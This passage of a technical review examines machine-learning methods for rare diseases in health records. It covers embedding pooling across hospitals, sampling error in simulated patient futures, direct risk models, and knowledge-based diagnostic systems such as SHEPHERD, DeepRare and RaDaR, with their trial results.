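MUGS takes the related codes from a medical hierarchy. It fits embeddings to each hospital's positive PMI values, with separate penalties on the code-specific part and the hospital correction. The penalty on the correction can shrink it to exactly zero, which gives the code the same embedding at both hospitals. This happened for bacterial enteritis, a gut infection, but epilepsy kept separate embeddings for children and adults. When a code has little data, its embedding can still be based on the part it shares with related codes.

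For codes found in fewer than one in 1,000 patients, both simple pooling and MUGS identified known medical relationships better than embeddings from the children's hospital alone. The single-hospital embeddings linked pulmonary hypertension to a degenerative eye disease, probably by coincidence, and missed bosentan, a drug used mainly to treat pulmonary hypertension. MUGS included bosentan and left out the eye disease.

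Pooling was less successful in a test on 91 children with a code for pulmonary hypertension. An expert had reviewed their records and found that 66 of them had the disease.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions of codes (SapBERT) | 0.710 |
| Embeddings from both hospitals, simply pooled | 0.924 |
| Number of pulmonary hypertension codes | 0.941 |
| Embeddings from the children's hospital alone | 0.951 |
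| MUGS | 0.961 |

Simple pooling did worse than counting codes. A likely reason is that most of the children had heart defects from birth, while the adults had acquired heart disease, so the extra data described a partly different illness. The differences are small for a sample of 91 patients, and the scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between random splits.

Li and colleagues say that MUGS is guaranteed to do no worse than training on a single hospital's data, because setting both penalties to zero gives separate embeddings for each hospital. This guarantee holds only if developers choose the right penalties, which is hard to check for a code with few patients. MUGS also treats any co-occurrence count below 200 as zero. This removes most chance overlaps, but a disease with 20 patients would keep only codes that appeared with it an average of at least ten times per patient. MUGS therefore suits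 uncommon codes in a large hospital better than very rare diseases.

MUGS needs only co-occurrence tables, which hospitals can share without exchanging patients' records. *Clinical knowledge extraction via sparse embedding regression (KESER) with multi-center large scale* also uses embeddings instead of individual records, with data from two large hospital systems. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, one of the two, contributed data on 12.6 million patients.

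Federated learning does the same for a whole prediction model. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back only the new parameters. A central server averages them, giving hospital h a weight in proportion to its number of patients, nₕ:

θ_new = Σₕ (nₕ / n) × θₕ.

The hospitals then start the next round from θ_new. If each takes only one small training step per round, the result is the same as a step on the pooled records. Hospitals usually take many steps per round so that they can communicate less often, but this causes problems with rare diseases. A hospital with two patients who have the disease may fit its copy of the model closely to those two, while a hospital with none only trains its copy to predict the disease less often.

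Federated learning solves the problem of access to records, but it does not make hospitals code them the same way. If one hospital gives a disease its own code and another files it under "other specified", the second hospital's cases count as patients without the disease. Li and colleagues had to merge laboratory codes because the two hospital systems used different ones for the same blood test. Even then, 1,221 of the 4,276 codes at the children's hospital had no counterpart at the other. The KnowRare paper lists federated learning among existing remedies for scarce data but does not include it in its comparison, and none of the studies discussed here tests it on a rare disease.

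One way to handle local differences is to retrain at each site with weak labels. Dong and colleagues also applied their text-mining program, which found rare diseases in discharge summaries, to radiology reports from the same American hospital and from NHS Tayside in Scotland. They retrained it on the new reports with labels generated by automatic rules, so nobody had to annotate those reports for training. Retraining and adjusting the settings raised precision by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the program still found almost every mention of a rare disease.

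### Which approach suits which disease

Borrowing data from patients with other diseases makes sense when a hospital wants to predict which of its Fabry patients will need intensive care, because patients with other kidney and heart diseases may need it too. It is less useful for finding undiagnosed Fabry patients. A model can learn from those data what kidney failure looks like, but not what distinguishes Fabry disease from other causes of kidney failure.

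Weak labels suit that second task if the records contain a sign that most diagnosed patients have and few others do. The American code for Fabry disease might work, but the international code is too broad. Where hospitals use the international code, mentions of "Fabry" in doctors' notes would probably work better. WEST also needs some trusted labels, and the 531 it used for pulmonary hypertension are more than most hospitals could collect for Fabry disease.

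Partner hospitals could supply more patients for training or testing if they first agree on what their codes mean. They may be most useful for testing, because existing tests are small. KnowRare's results depend on about 20 patients per dataset, WEST's on 106 and the MUGS classification test on 91. Confirmed cases from other hospitals would make those tests more precise, but more patients with other diseases or uncertain labels would not.

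## Rare events in models that forecast patient histories

Even a model that has learned from enough patients with a rare disease can give useless estimates of a patient's risk if it makes predictions by simulation. Most generative record models learn to predict the next event in a patient's record, and a program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures.

### Counting simulated futures

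To estimate a patient's risk of a Fabry diagnosis over two years, the program gives the model the patient's record and draws the next event at random, using the probabilities the model predicts. It adds this event to the record and repeats until two years have passed. It generates K such futures, and the estimated risk is the share that contain a code for Fabry disease.

Nagarathnam and colleagues simulated 60 futures (K = 60) to predict disease events with Curiosity-0826-4B, the newer of Epic's models. The estimated risk must therefore be a multiple of 1/60 (0, 1.7%, 3.3% and so on). If p is the risk the model would give with unlimited simulations, the chance that none of the K futures contains the disease is (1 − p)^K, and the typical error relative to p is √[(1 − p)/(pK)].

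| Risk (p) | Chance of an estimate of zero, K = 60 | Simulations needed for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 900 |
| 1% | 55% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 94% | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | about 1,000,000 |

When the true risk is 0.1%, 94% of patients get an estimate of exactly zero, and the others get an estimate at least 17 times the true risk. When the true risk is 1%, 55% still get zero. If a doctor compared one patient from each group, the patient at higher risk would have the higher estimate only 43% of the time, and the two would tie 53% of the time.

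Running 100,000 simulations per patient is impractical. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, needed more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors to reproduce the simulations of one earlier study.

Running more simulations reduces the sampling error in the estimate of the model's probability, but that probability may itself be wrong. Waxler and colleagues tested the first Curiosity models for such errors by simulating 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and comparing each diagnosis category's frequency in the simulations with its frequency in the real records. For the largest model, the two frequencies typically differed by a factor of about 1.9. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because a rare category appears in the real records of only a few of the 20,000 patients.

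### Curiosity's forecasts

Each simulated future has a maximum length, which for disease events in the newer model is 4,000 tokens. For a patient with many visits and tests, a future can reach this limit before it covers two years. The program then makes up to two more attempts to reach two years, and discards the future if it still falls short and does not contain the disease. If one of 60 futures contains the disease, 39 reach two years without it, and the other 20 are discarded, the estimate is 1/40 (2.5%) instead of 1/60 (about 1.7%). The rule therefore tends to raise estimates for patients with many visits and tests, who may include many people with complicated rare diseases.

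The 2025 models show the clearest sign of doing poorly on less common outcomes. Waxler and colleagues used 60 simulations per patient to predict the first diagnosis of six diseases within two years. For each disease, they compared the largest model with the best of several ordinary models trained for that disease alone.

| Disease | Patients diagnosed within two years | AUROC, Curiosity | AUROC, separate model | AUPRC, Curiosity | AUPRC, separate model |
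|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.3% | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Dementia | 0.6% | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.152 | 0.106 |
| Asthma | 0.8% | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 1.1% | 0.839 | 0.828 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
| Heart failure | 1.3% | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.184 | 0.125 |

Curiosity had the higher AUPRC for all six diseases but the higher AUROC for only one. This pattern would arise if many patients were tied at an estimate of zero because none of their 60 simulated futures contained the disease. Those ties affect AUROC, which depends on the order of all patients, more than AUPRC, which depends mostly on the patients with the highest estimates. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that they ran too few simulations. They varied the number of simulations in three groups of tasks, and this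 group was the most sensitive to it.

None of these diseases is rare, and even the lowest figure, 0.3%, is six times the EU limit for a rare disease. The newer model's AUROCs for the same six diseases were within 2% of its predecessor's. Nagarathnam and colleagues did not test disease prediction in children under two, because the outcomes were too rare at that age to measure performance reliably. They recommend further tests on events of different frequencies.

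Some events are common among patients with a rare disease. Sickle cell disease counts as rare in the US, where it affects roughly 100,000 people, but 34% of the patients with it in the 2025 test had a sickle cell crisis within two years. At that risk, the typical error from 60 simulations is only about 6 percentage points. Curiosity predicted these crises with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.886 for the best separate model.

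Similarly, when Waxler and colleagues tested predictions for patients about to be diagnosed with one of nine rheumatic diseases, the predictions were not clearly worse for the less common diseases. The AUROC was 0.66 for systemic sclerosis, a rare disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs, and 0.70 for osteoarthritis. But the researchers chose patients who they knew would get one of the nine diagnoses, so systemic sclerosis was far more common in the test than in the population.

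### Asking for the risk directly

Developers can avoid simulation by training a model to answer the question directly. *EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) trained a Transformer on questions of the form "Will this code appear in this patient's record between these two times?"

The network reads the patient's latest 256 events and the time window, and condenses them into a list of numbers, h. The risk for code c is then

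p = σ(h · E_c + β_c),

where E_c is the code's embedding, β_c is a learned number that allows for how common the code is, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose that β_c is −9.2, which on its own corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000. If h · E_c is 2.3, the risk is 0.1%, and if it is 4.6, the risk is 1%. A simulating model would probably give both patients an estimate of zero, but EveryQuery can tell them apart.

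A question can also include conditions. For example, a question about readmission within 30 days of discharge can specify that the patient leaves hospital alive.

EveryQuery was trained on 5 million points sampled from patients' histories, each paired with five random time windows. Because h does not depend on the code, every window trains the predictions for all codes. The loss is binary cross-entropy averaged over the codes, so common diseases can still dominate the shared parameters. To improve predictions for rare codes, EveryQuery can average each code's embedding with those of the broader categories above it, much as GRAM does.

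Chandak and colleagues compared EveryQuery with a model that simulated 20 futures per patient. They trained both models on MIMIC-IV, NWICU (a smaller intensive-care dataset) and the records of 1.9 million patients at a large academic medical centre. In the last two columns of the table, a negative correlation means the figure tended to be higher for rarer outcomes.

| Dataset | Outcomes tested | EveryQuery's mean AUROC | Lead over simulation | Correlation of AUROC with prevalence | Correlation of lead with prevalence |
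|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 38 | 0.849 | 0.143 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| NWICU | 27 | 0.866 | 0.016 | −0.59 | +0.23 |
| Medical centre | 100 | 0.836 | 0.127 | −0.38 | −0.61 |

EveryQuery's AUROC rose as outcomes became rarer in all three datasets. The simulating model's AUROC fell as outcomes became rarer at the medical centre (correlation with outcome frequency +0.45) and showed no clear trend in MIMIC-IV (+0.11). On NWICU, neither EveryQuery's average lead over the simulating model nor the trend in that lead was statistically significant.

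EveryQuery's AUROC may rise partly because the rare outcomes happen to be easier to predict. At the medical centre, its AUROC was 0.921 for death within a year, which affected 1% of patients, but only 0.543 for another outpatient visit within a year, which 73% of patients had. A patient's record probably contains clearer signs of approaching death than of another outpatient visit. EveryQuery's growing lead over the other model is better evidence, because both models had to predict the same outcomes.

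Part of that lead comes from the small number of simulations. With K = 20 simulations, a patient with a 1% risk gets an estimate of zero 82% of the time. The two models also differ in training objective and size, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to simulation. The simulating model did better on some outcomes, scoring 0.762 against 0.662 for emergency visits within 30 days, which 2.5% of patients had.

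The researchers then repeated the comparison on randomly generated questions, and EveryQuery's lead grew as outcomes became rarer in all three datasets. But they dropped questions with fewer than 40 positive cases. If each of the medical centre's 27,019 test patients counted once, the rarest outcome that could be included would affect about 0.15% of them, three times the EU limit for a rare disease.

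The simulating model needs about 580 times as much computing as EveryQuery to answer one question. EveryQuery's advantage shrinks when a hospital asks several questions about the same patient, because one set of simulated futures can answer all of them.

Risk estimates from simulated futures are also consistent across time windows. A future that contains a disease within one year also contains it within two, so the two-year risk can't be lower than the one-year risk. EveryQuery doesn't guarantee this. Its predicted risk rose with the length of the window for 98.5% of the patient-code combinations tested in MIMIC-IV but only 87.5% of those in NWICU.

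### Getting more from each simulation

Two methods from Solo and colleagues, SCOPE and REACH, still simulate patients' futures but use the model's probabilities instead of counting outcomes. At every step of a simulation, the model calculates the probability that the next event is the disease, and then a random draw determines whether it happens, which is the only information that counting uses.

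SCOPE adds up the probabilities, stopping when the disease occurs or the time window ends. If pₜ is the probability at step t, the estimate from one future is

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

This gives the right answer on average. A step where the disease has a 0.4% probability adds 1 to the count 0.4% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.004, which is the amount SCOPE adds every time.

REACH forbids the disease from occurring in the simulation but records how likely it would have been at each step. The estimate from one future is the chance that it would have occurred at least once:

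1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

SCOPE and REACH give nearly the same answer for rare events but differ for common ones. In a three-step future where the event's probabilities are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, SCOPE gives 0.700% and REACH gives 0.699%. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 30% and the event does not happen, SCOPE gives 120%, which is impossible as a risk, while REACH gives 79%. Capping SCOPE's estimates at 100% makes them too low on average.

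Solo and colleagues prove that REACH never has a larger sampling error than counting or SCOPE with the same number of simulated futures. SCOPE has no such guarantee, but it can use the same set of futures for any number of diseases. REACH needs extra simulation for each disease, because the program has to redo the end of every ordinary future in which that disease occurred. For a disease with a risk of 0.1%, the program redoes only about one future in 1,000.

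REACH could need far fewer futures than counting. If a patient's risk is 0.1% and the REACH estimates from single futures have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the average of 100 futures has a typical error of 10% of the risk. Counting would need about 100,000 futures to be as accurate.

The researchers tested SCOPE and REACH on patients who had been in hospital for 24 hours, using MIMIC-IV and records from the University of Chicago. They measured how many tokens each method had to generate to come within 0.01 of the AUROC from counting 100 futures. For six of the 11 outcomes, the table shows how many times fewer tokens SCOPE and REACH needed than counting.

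| Outcome | SCOPE, MIMIC-IV | REACH, MIMIC-IV | SCOPE, Chicago | REACH, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low potassium | 85 | 83 | 75 | 73 |
| Very high sodium | 85 | 83 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Very low sodium | 43 | 41 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Death in hospital | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Anemia | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Admission to intensive care | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

For very low potassium in MIMIC-IV, SCOPE needed only about 600 tokens per patient, apparently a single simulated future, to match the AUROC from counting outcomes across 100 futures. This is partly because that AUROC was easy to match. For several of the rarest outcomes, the AUROC from counting was still rising at 100 futures, so sampling error had lowered it.

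The savings depend on how suddenly an outcome occurs as well as how rare it is. Solo and colleagues attribute the poor result for intensive care to earlier events in the record that usually signal an admission. An admission is nearly certain in simulated futures that contain those events and very unlikely in the rest, so using the probabilities adds little to simply counting the futures with an admission.

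The diagnosis of a rare disease may follow the same pattern. Suppose the model assigns Fabry disease a substantial probability only after a referral to a geneticist, which happens in one future in 500, and half of the referrals lead to the diagnosis. The overall risk is 0.1%, but there is an 89% chance that none of 60 sampled futures will include a referral. SCOPE and REACH will then estimate a risk close to zero, as counting does.

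Both methods also require the outcome to be a single token. Curiosity splits the code for Fabry disease into two tokens, so its developers would have to add a special token for the complete diagnosis. Neither method can correct a model that has learned the wrong probability from too few patients.

### TEDDY's results for rare conditions

TEDDY, the children's model described earlier, is the best evidence that models don't always do worse on rare conditions. Neeley and colleagues trained it on about 73 million diagnoses from 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital. They tested it by reading the risk from a single prediction, without simulation.

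At the start of a visit, TEDDY gives each code a score, z_c. The probability that the next event is code c is

exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k).

For each condition, the researchers took children's scores at the start of the visit when they were first diagnosed, before the model received any of that day's codes. They compared these with scores from children never diagnosed with the condition, weighted to match the diagnosed children by sex and age. Because the scores can take any value, rare conditions do not produce ties at zero.

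TEDDY's median AUROC was 0.72 across 797 conditions. An LSTM, the best of four other networks trained on the same records, had a median of 0.63. TEDDY ranked children at least as well for the 225 rarest conditions (recorded in fewer than 5 in 10,000 children) as for the other 572. For 202 of the 225 (90%), the 95% confidence interval was entirely above chance.

The rare group leaves out the rarest diseases, because the researchers excluded any condition with fewer than 20 cases in the test set. That set contained 5% of the patients, or about 80,000. The rare group therefore consists mostly of conditions that affect between 2.5 and 5 in 10,000 children, which corresponds to about 20 to 40 test cases. A disease that affects one child in 40,000 would have had about two test cases, too few to include.

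The training set was 18 times larger than the test set, so most of the rare conditions had roughly 360 to 720 training cases. TEDDY shows that a few hundred patients can be enough but provides no evidence about diseases with 20 patients. Some of its shortened codes also pool the patients of several rare diseases.

With 40 test cases, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.09, and with 20 cases it is about 0.13. The AUROC for a rare condition therefore had to be roughly 0.6 for its confidence interval to exclude 0.5, the value expected by chance. If the model had learned nothing about any of the 225 conditions, only about six would have reached that threshold by chance, so the overall result is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the estimates for individual conditions are imprecise.

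A bigger concern is that the researchers did not match the two groups on length of history in this analysis. Children with rare congenital diseases often have long records by the time a particular diagnosis appears, while many children in the comparison group may have had only a few visits. A model could get a good AUROC by recognising children who are often in hospital, without learning anything specific to the disease.

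Neeley and colleagues did match patients on length of history in separate tests of asthma and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Length alone then gave an AUROC of about 0.51, while TEDDY reached 0.79 for asthma and 0.85 for ADHD. For these two conditions, TEDDY had clearly learned more than record length, but both are common. Repeating the matched test on the 225 rare conditions would show whether this also holds for them.

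The headline result also concerns the day of diagnosis, when doctors may already have spent months investigating. In a separate analysis by lead time, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the month before diagnosis, 0.68 at six to 12 months and 0.60 at more than two years. The published figures do not separate rare from common conditions at these longer intervals, so it is unclear how early TEDDY can detect the rare ones.

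Finally, rare conditions in a children's hospital may be easier to rank. A child with a genetic syndrome often has an unusual combination of earlier diagnoses, while almost any child can get an ear infection. This explanation would fit Lee and Sun's finding that a rare concept can have a stable embedding if its neighbours are consistent. If it is right, models might rank the same conditions even better with data from more patients.

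Two other large models, Delphi-2M and ReClaim, each predict more than 1,000 diagnoses. Delphi-2M learned from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, and Neeley and colleagues based TEDDY's training objective on it. ReClaim, which they also cite, was trained on insurance claims from more than 200 million Americans and had a mean AUROC of 0.756 for predicting new diseases. A model can do well on average across so many diseases and still do poorly on the rare ones. Waxler and colleagues did not break down Curiosity's accuracy by prevalence either.

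A more direct test would group diseases by number of training patients and use the same model to make each prediction twice, once by counting simulated futures and once with REACH. If the performance gap between rare and common diseases were smaller with REACH, sampling error would be part of the cause. Any gap that remained with enough REACH simulations would come from the model's own probabilities or from differences between the diseases.

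## Diagnosing from medical knowledge instead of patient counts

A doctor who has never seen a patient with Fabry disease can still recognise it from a textbook description of burning pain in the hands and feet, dark red spots on the skin and kidney failure. The systems in this section work in a similar way. They compare a patient's symptoms with published knowledge, so they can suggest a disease that no patient in their training data had. By contrast, the models that use the text embeddings described earlier still learn mainly from patient records.

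### SHEPHERD: diseases, symptoms and genes in one network

*Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* describes SHEPHERD, a neural network from Harvard's Zitnik Lab for diagnosing patients with suspected genetic diseases. Its medical knowledge comes from a graph of 105,220 diseases, genes, symptoms and other items, with about 1.1 million links between them. The symptoms are terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities. In such a graph, Fabry disease is linked to its symptoms and to GLA, the gene that causes it.

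SHEPHERD first learns an embedding for every item by predicting which items are linked. It then represents each patient as a weighted combination of their symptoms' embeddings, much as GRAM combines a code with its ancestors.

Training adjusts the weights and the embeddings to place patients close to the gene or disease responsible for their symptoms and far from the others. This stage needs patients with known diagnoses, and there are too few real ones, so the developers used more than 40,000 patients that another program had simulated from medical knowledge, covering over 2,000 rare diseases. The lab says in its summary that it trained SHEPHERD only on simulated patients, but for the gene-ranking results below the developers also used two groups of real patients, one of 146 and one of 1,431.

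The test group was 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for patients whom other doctors have failed to diagnose. They had 299 diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one patient in the group. SHEPHERD had to find the gene responsible, either in a short list of candidates selected by experts or in a longer list from an automatic filter.

| | Short list (average 13 genes) | Long list (average 244 genes) |
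|---|---|---|
| Correct gene ranked first | 40% | 21% |
| Correct gene in the top five | 85% | 38% |

SHEPHERD's accuracy had little relation to how common a disease was, as roughly measured by the disease's number of entries in a public database of genetic variants. One patient had a new disorder caused by the gene PRKAR1B. The graph did not link this gene directly to any disease or to any of the patient's symptoms, but SHEPHERD still ranked it third on the short list and fourth on the long one because the graph connected it to the symptoms indirectly.

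These are good results for diseases with one patient each, but the task is much narrower than diagnosis from a medical record. Specialists had already examined the patients and sequenced their DNA. All 465 had a diagnosis by the time of the study, and patients who remain undiagnosed may be harder to diagnose. An older method called HiPhive, part of the widely used program Exomiser, did about as well without a neural network.

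PhenoBrain, the system in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, turns medical knowledge into training data more simply. Its developers treat each disease's published symptom list as one patient, then create more patients by blending two of these lists, much as SMOTE does, or by replacing some symptoms with vaguer or unrelated ones.

### DeepRare: searching before answering

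Large language models have already read much of what doctors have published about rare diseases, but they may remember it poorly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, describe DeepRare, which has a language model look things up before it answers. It works in five steps:

1. A language model converts the doctor's description into HPO terms.
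2. DeepRare searches the web, medical databases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, and runs older diagnostic programs such as PhenoBrain.
3. The language model drafts a list of possible diseases.
4. It looks up each disease on the list and checks it against the patient's symptoms. If it rules out all of them, it returns to the second step and searches more widely.
5. It produces a ranked list with explanations and links to the evidence.

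The searching made a large difference. On five public datasets, the language model DeepSeek-V3 ranked the correct disease first in 27% of cases by itself and in 57% as part of DeepRare. However, DeepRare uses more than general knowledge. Its case bank includes thousands of earlier patients from two of the hospitals that supplied test cases, so it may do less well at a hospital with no such collection.

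Accuracy also varied widely with the source of the cases.

| Source | Cases | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases (MME) | 40 | 78% |
| Cases shared by families and researchers (MyGene2) | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 975 | 58% |
| Hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 1,875 | 29% |

The final version in *Nature*, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports an overall figure of 57%. This is an average that weights each dataset equally, so the 40 published cases count as much as the 1,875 from Boston.

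DeepRare also did better than five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, it ranked the correct disease first 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians, who could use search engines. But like DeepRare, the physicians received only the HPO terms, without the original notes that doctors normally have.

Ten specialists checked the references that DeepRare gave for 180 cases and judged 95% of them reliable and relevant. Most of the rest were links to pages that did not exist or evidence for a wrong diagnosis. However, a doctor who checked the references would miss most of DeepRare's diagnostic errors. In a review of 200 cases where the right disease was missing from its top five, only 5% of the failures came from false statements or misuse of the evidence. In 41%, DeepRare gave too much weight to nonspecific symptoms and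 too little to distinctive ones, and in 39% it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one.

### RaDaR: a trial with physicians

*Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (BMJ, 2026), a short comment on the system DeepRare, calls DeepRare's clinical impact unproven. The best evidence so far that such a system helps doctors comes from a randomized trial of a different one, RaDaR, reported by Chen, Zhou and colleagues in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026).

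RaDaR is a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It was trained on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. To make a synthetic patient, a program chooses up to three frequent symptoms from Orphanet's description of a disease and adds others with a probability that depends on how common they are. It then makes a few symptoms vaguer, mixes in some from similar diseases and drops others. GPT-4o writes a case report from the resulting list without being given the name of the disease, which keeps it from producing a textbook case. GPT-4o then gets the name and corrects any mistakes.

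In experiments with a smaller version of the model, training on the synthetic cases alone gave an accuracy of 39%, compared with 38% for real case reports alone. Adding the synthetic cases to the real ones helped most for diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7 percentage points.

The trial recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, and 76 completed it. Each diagnosed five real cases from their own specialty, first without help and then with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR.

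| | Search only | Search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| High confidence when wrong | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32) and took no extra time. But physicians using it were much more confident in the errors they did make, and a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one. Based on these figures, confident wrong answers made up about 33% of all cases with RaDaR and 20% with search alone.

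The trial also differed from ordinary practice in ways that probably favoured RaDaR. Every case was a rare disease, and the physicians had signed up for a study of rare disease diagnosis, so they had no reason to consider common explanations. The search-only group could not use a language model, so the trial does not show whether RaDaR is better than a general chatbot. On records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the general model gpt-oss-120b listed the right disease among its top five diagnoses 62% of the time, close to RaDaR's 67%.

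Chen and colleagues also checked the records of 113 patients to see whether RaDaR would have suggested the right disease earlier than their doctors did. It did so for 61% of them when allowed up to ten suggestions per visit. The average lead was 1.9 months. These patients had waited an average of 46 months from first symptoms until a doctor suspected the disease, and 40 of those months passed before they reached the specialist hospitals in the study. RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it during that earlier period, but the study had no records from that period.

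RaDaR's training data cover 5,877 diseases and leave out nearly 2,000 others, because nobody has compiled the symptom descriptions needed to generate synthetic cases for them. RaDaR improved on diseases without synthetic cases, but it was less accurate on them. Diseases with few patients often have short or missing descriptions too, so written knowledge only partly makes up for the shortage of data.

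### From published cases to hospital notes

Published cases are usually typical and well documented. A language model may also have been trained on them, so a correct answer could come partly from memory. RaDaR's developers say they can't rule this out for their public test cases.

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, built a test from ordinary hospital notes. They searched the notes of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients with RDMA, the program described earlier that finds rare diseases in text. Four medical students checked the results and kept a diagnosis only if at least three of them agreed, which left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses. Five openly available language models then received each patient's symptoms, also extracted by RDMA, and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

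The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the correct disease first for 20% of the diagnoses and in the top ten for 40%. Eiz AlDin and colleagues report that the top-ten score was about 35% lower than in an earlier study that used ICD codes as labels. DeepRare scored 29% on patients from the same hospital, which suggests a similar drop in performance compared with published cases.

The way the test presents the patient may be part of the reason. The lists contained 128 symptoms on average, about ten times as many as in some published datasets. Many of these symptoms probably had nothing to do with the rare disease, since a hospital stay for pneumonia can produce dozens of abnormal findings in a patient who also has Fabry disease. A list also leaves out the order of events and what the doctor emphasized.

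RaDaR's results on hospital records support this explanation. With the full text, cut off before the first mention of the diagnosis, it had the right disease in its top five for 67% to 84% of patients at three Chinese hospitals and 48% at one in Singapore. With only a list of symptoms, its accuracy at the Chinese hospitals fell to between 29% and 56%. It was then about level with DeepRare, which had been 21 to 35 percentage points behind. (That comparison is rough, because the researchers could not run all of DeepRare's components.)

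Language models therefore show some promise on hospital records, at least when they can read the notes themselves. But RaDaR's patients were at large specialist centres, where the notes may describe months of relevant tests. MIMIC-RD is closer to ordinary hospital care, but it tested none of the strongest models and did not give the models it tested the full notes. It would be useful to run current models on the full notes of its 145 patients, with every mention of the diagnosis removed.

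Evidence on whether language models beat older programs is also mixed. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) concluded that traditional tools were still more accurate. RaDaR later did better than such tools on 5,213 cases from the same group of researchers, but the cases came from published studies, some of which may have been in RaDaR's training data.

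### Accuracy and confidence for the rarest diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether diagnosis from medical knowledge also becomes less accurate as diseases become rarer. They used 2,000 published patient cases and gave every system the same HPO terms. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct diagnosis first. "Ultra-rare" here means fewer than one person in 100,000.

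| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical language model) | 47% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 50% | 22% |
| Exomiser, without DNA data | 21% | 13% |
| Simple comparison of symptom lists | 31% | 26% |

The language models did much worse on ultra-rare diseases, while the simple comparison program, which gives more weight to unusual symptoms, did only slightly worse. A likely reason is that language models also learn from frequency, specifically how often people write about a disease. The comparison program has one profile for each disease, however well known it is.

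The size of the drop depends on how the results are averaged. When every case counts equally, the small language models' accuracy is nine to 25 times as high for less rare diseases as for ultra-rare ones, but 35% of the less rare cases are neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disease. Counting every disease equally reduces the ratio to between two and six.

The comparison program's 26% accuracy may also be too high, because the same curator often wrote both the patient's record and the disease profile. Jiang and colleagues corrected for this by removing symptoms that came only from the patient's own publication. A stricter correction, which probably removes too much, lowered accuracy to 5%. Accuracy averaged 23% on three independent groups of patients.

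A system that is usually wrong could still be useful if doctors knew when to trust it. In selective prediction, a system endorses its first answer only for the patients where it is most confident and leaves the rest for review. If it is right for a share p of all patients and endorses a share c, the accuracy of the endorsed answers can be at most

p / c, or 100% if that is lower.

For example, the best of the small models on ultra-rare diseases is right for 46 patients in 1,000. If it endorses 100 of those 1,000 answers, at most 46 can be right, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is right for 224 in 1,000, so all 100 of its endorsed answers could be right.

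Models varied greatly in how well their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers. For ultra-rare diseases, the AUROC was 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to chance, and 0.91 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. But even Qwen was badly overconfident. Of the 16% of answers in which it was most confident, only 16% were right. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to 80% of the most confident tenth were right. However, many answers had the same stated confidence, and this figure was calculated by breaking ties in the model's favour.

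For programs that score every disease, the gap between the first and second scores can be a better guide to whether the top-ranked disease is correct than the first score is. Suppose one patient has 30 recorded symptoms, and the top two diseases score 14.0 and 13.8. Another patient has five symptoms, and the top two score 6.0 and 2.0. The first patient has the higher top score, mainly because a long list of symptoms matches many diseases, but the second patient's diagnosis is clearer. Exomiser's accuracy was 29% in the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, compared with 13% overall.

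The gap does not show whether the right disease is among the candidates. A patient whose disease has no profile may match one listed disease slightly and the others even less, which could produce a large gap and a wrong answer. In the rare-disease test the right answer was always available, so Jiang and colleagues examined this problem with other tasks, such as finding scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. When they removed some of the right answers, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting the missing answers.

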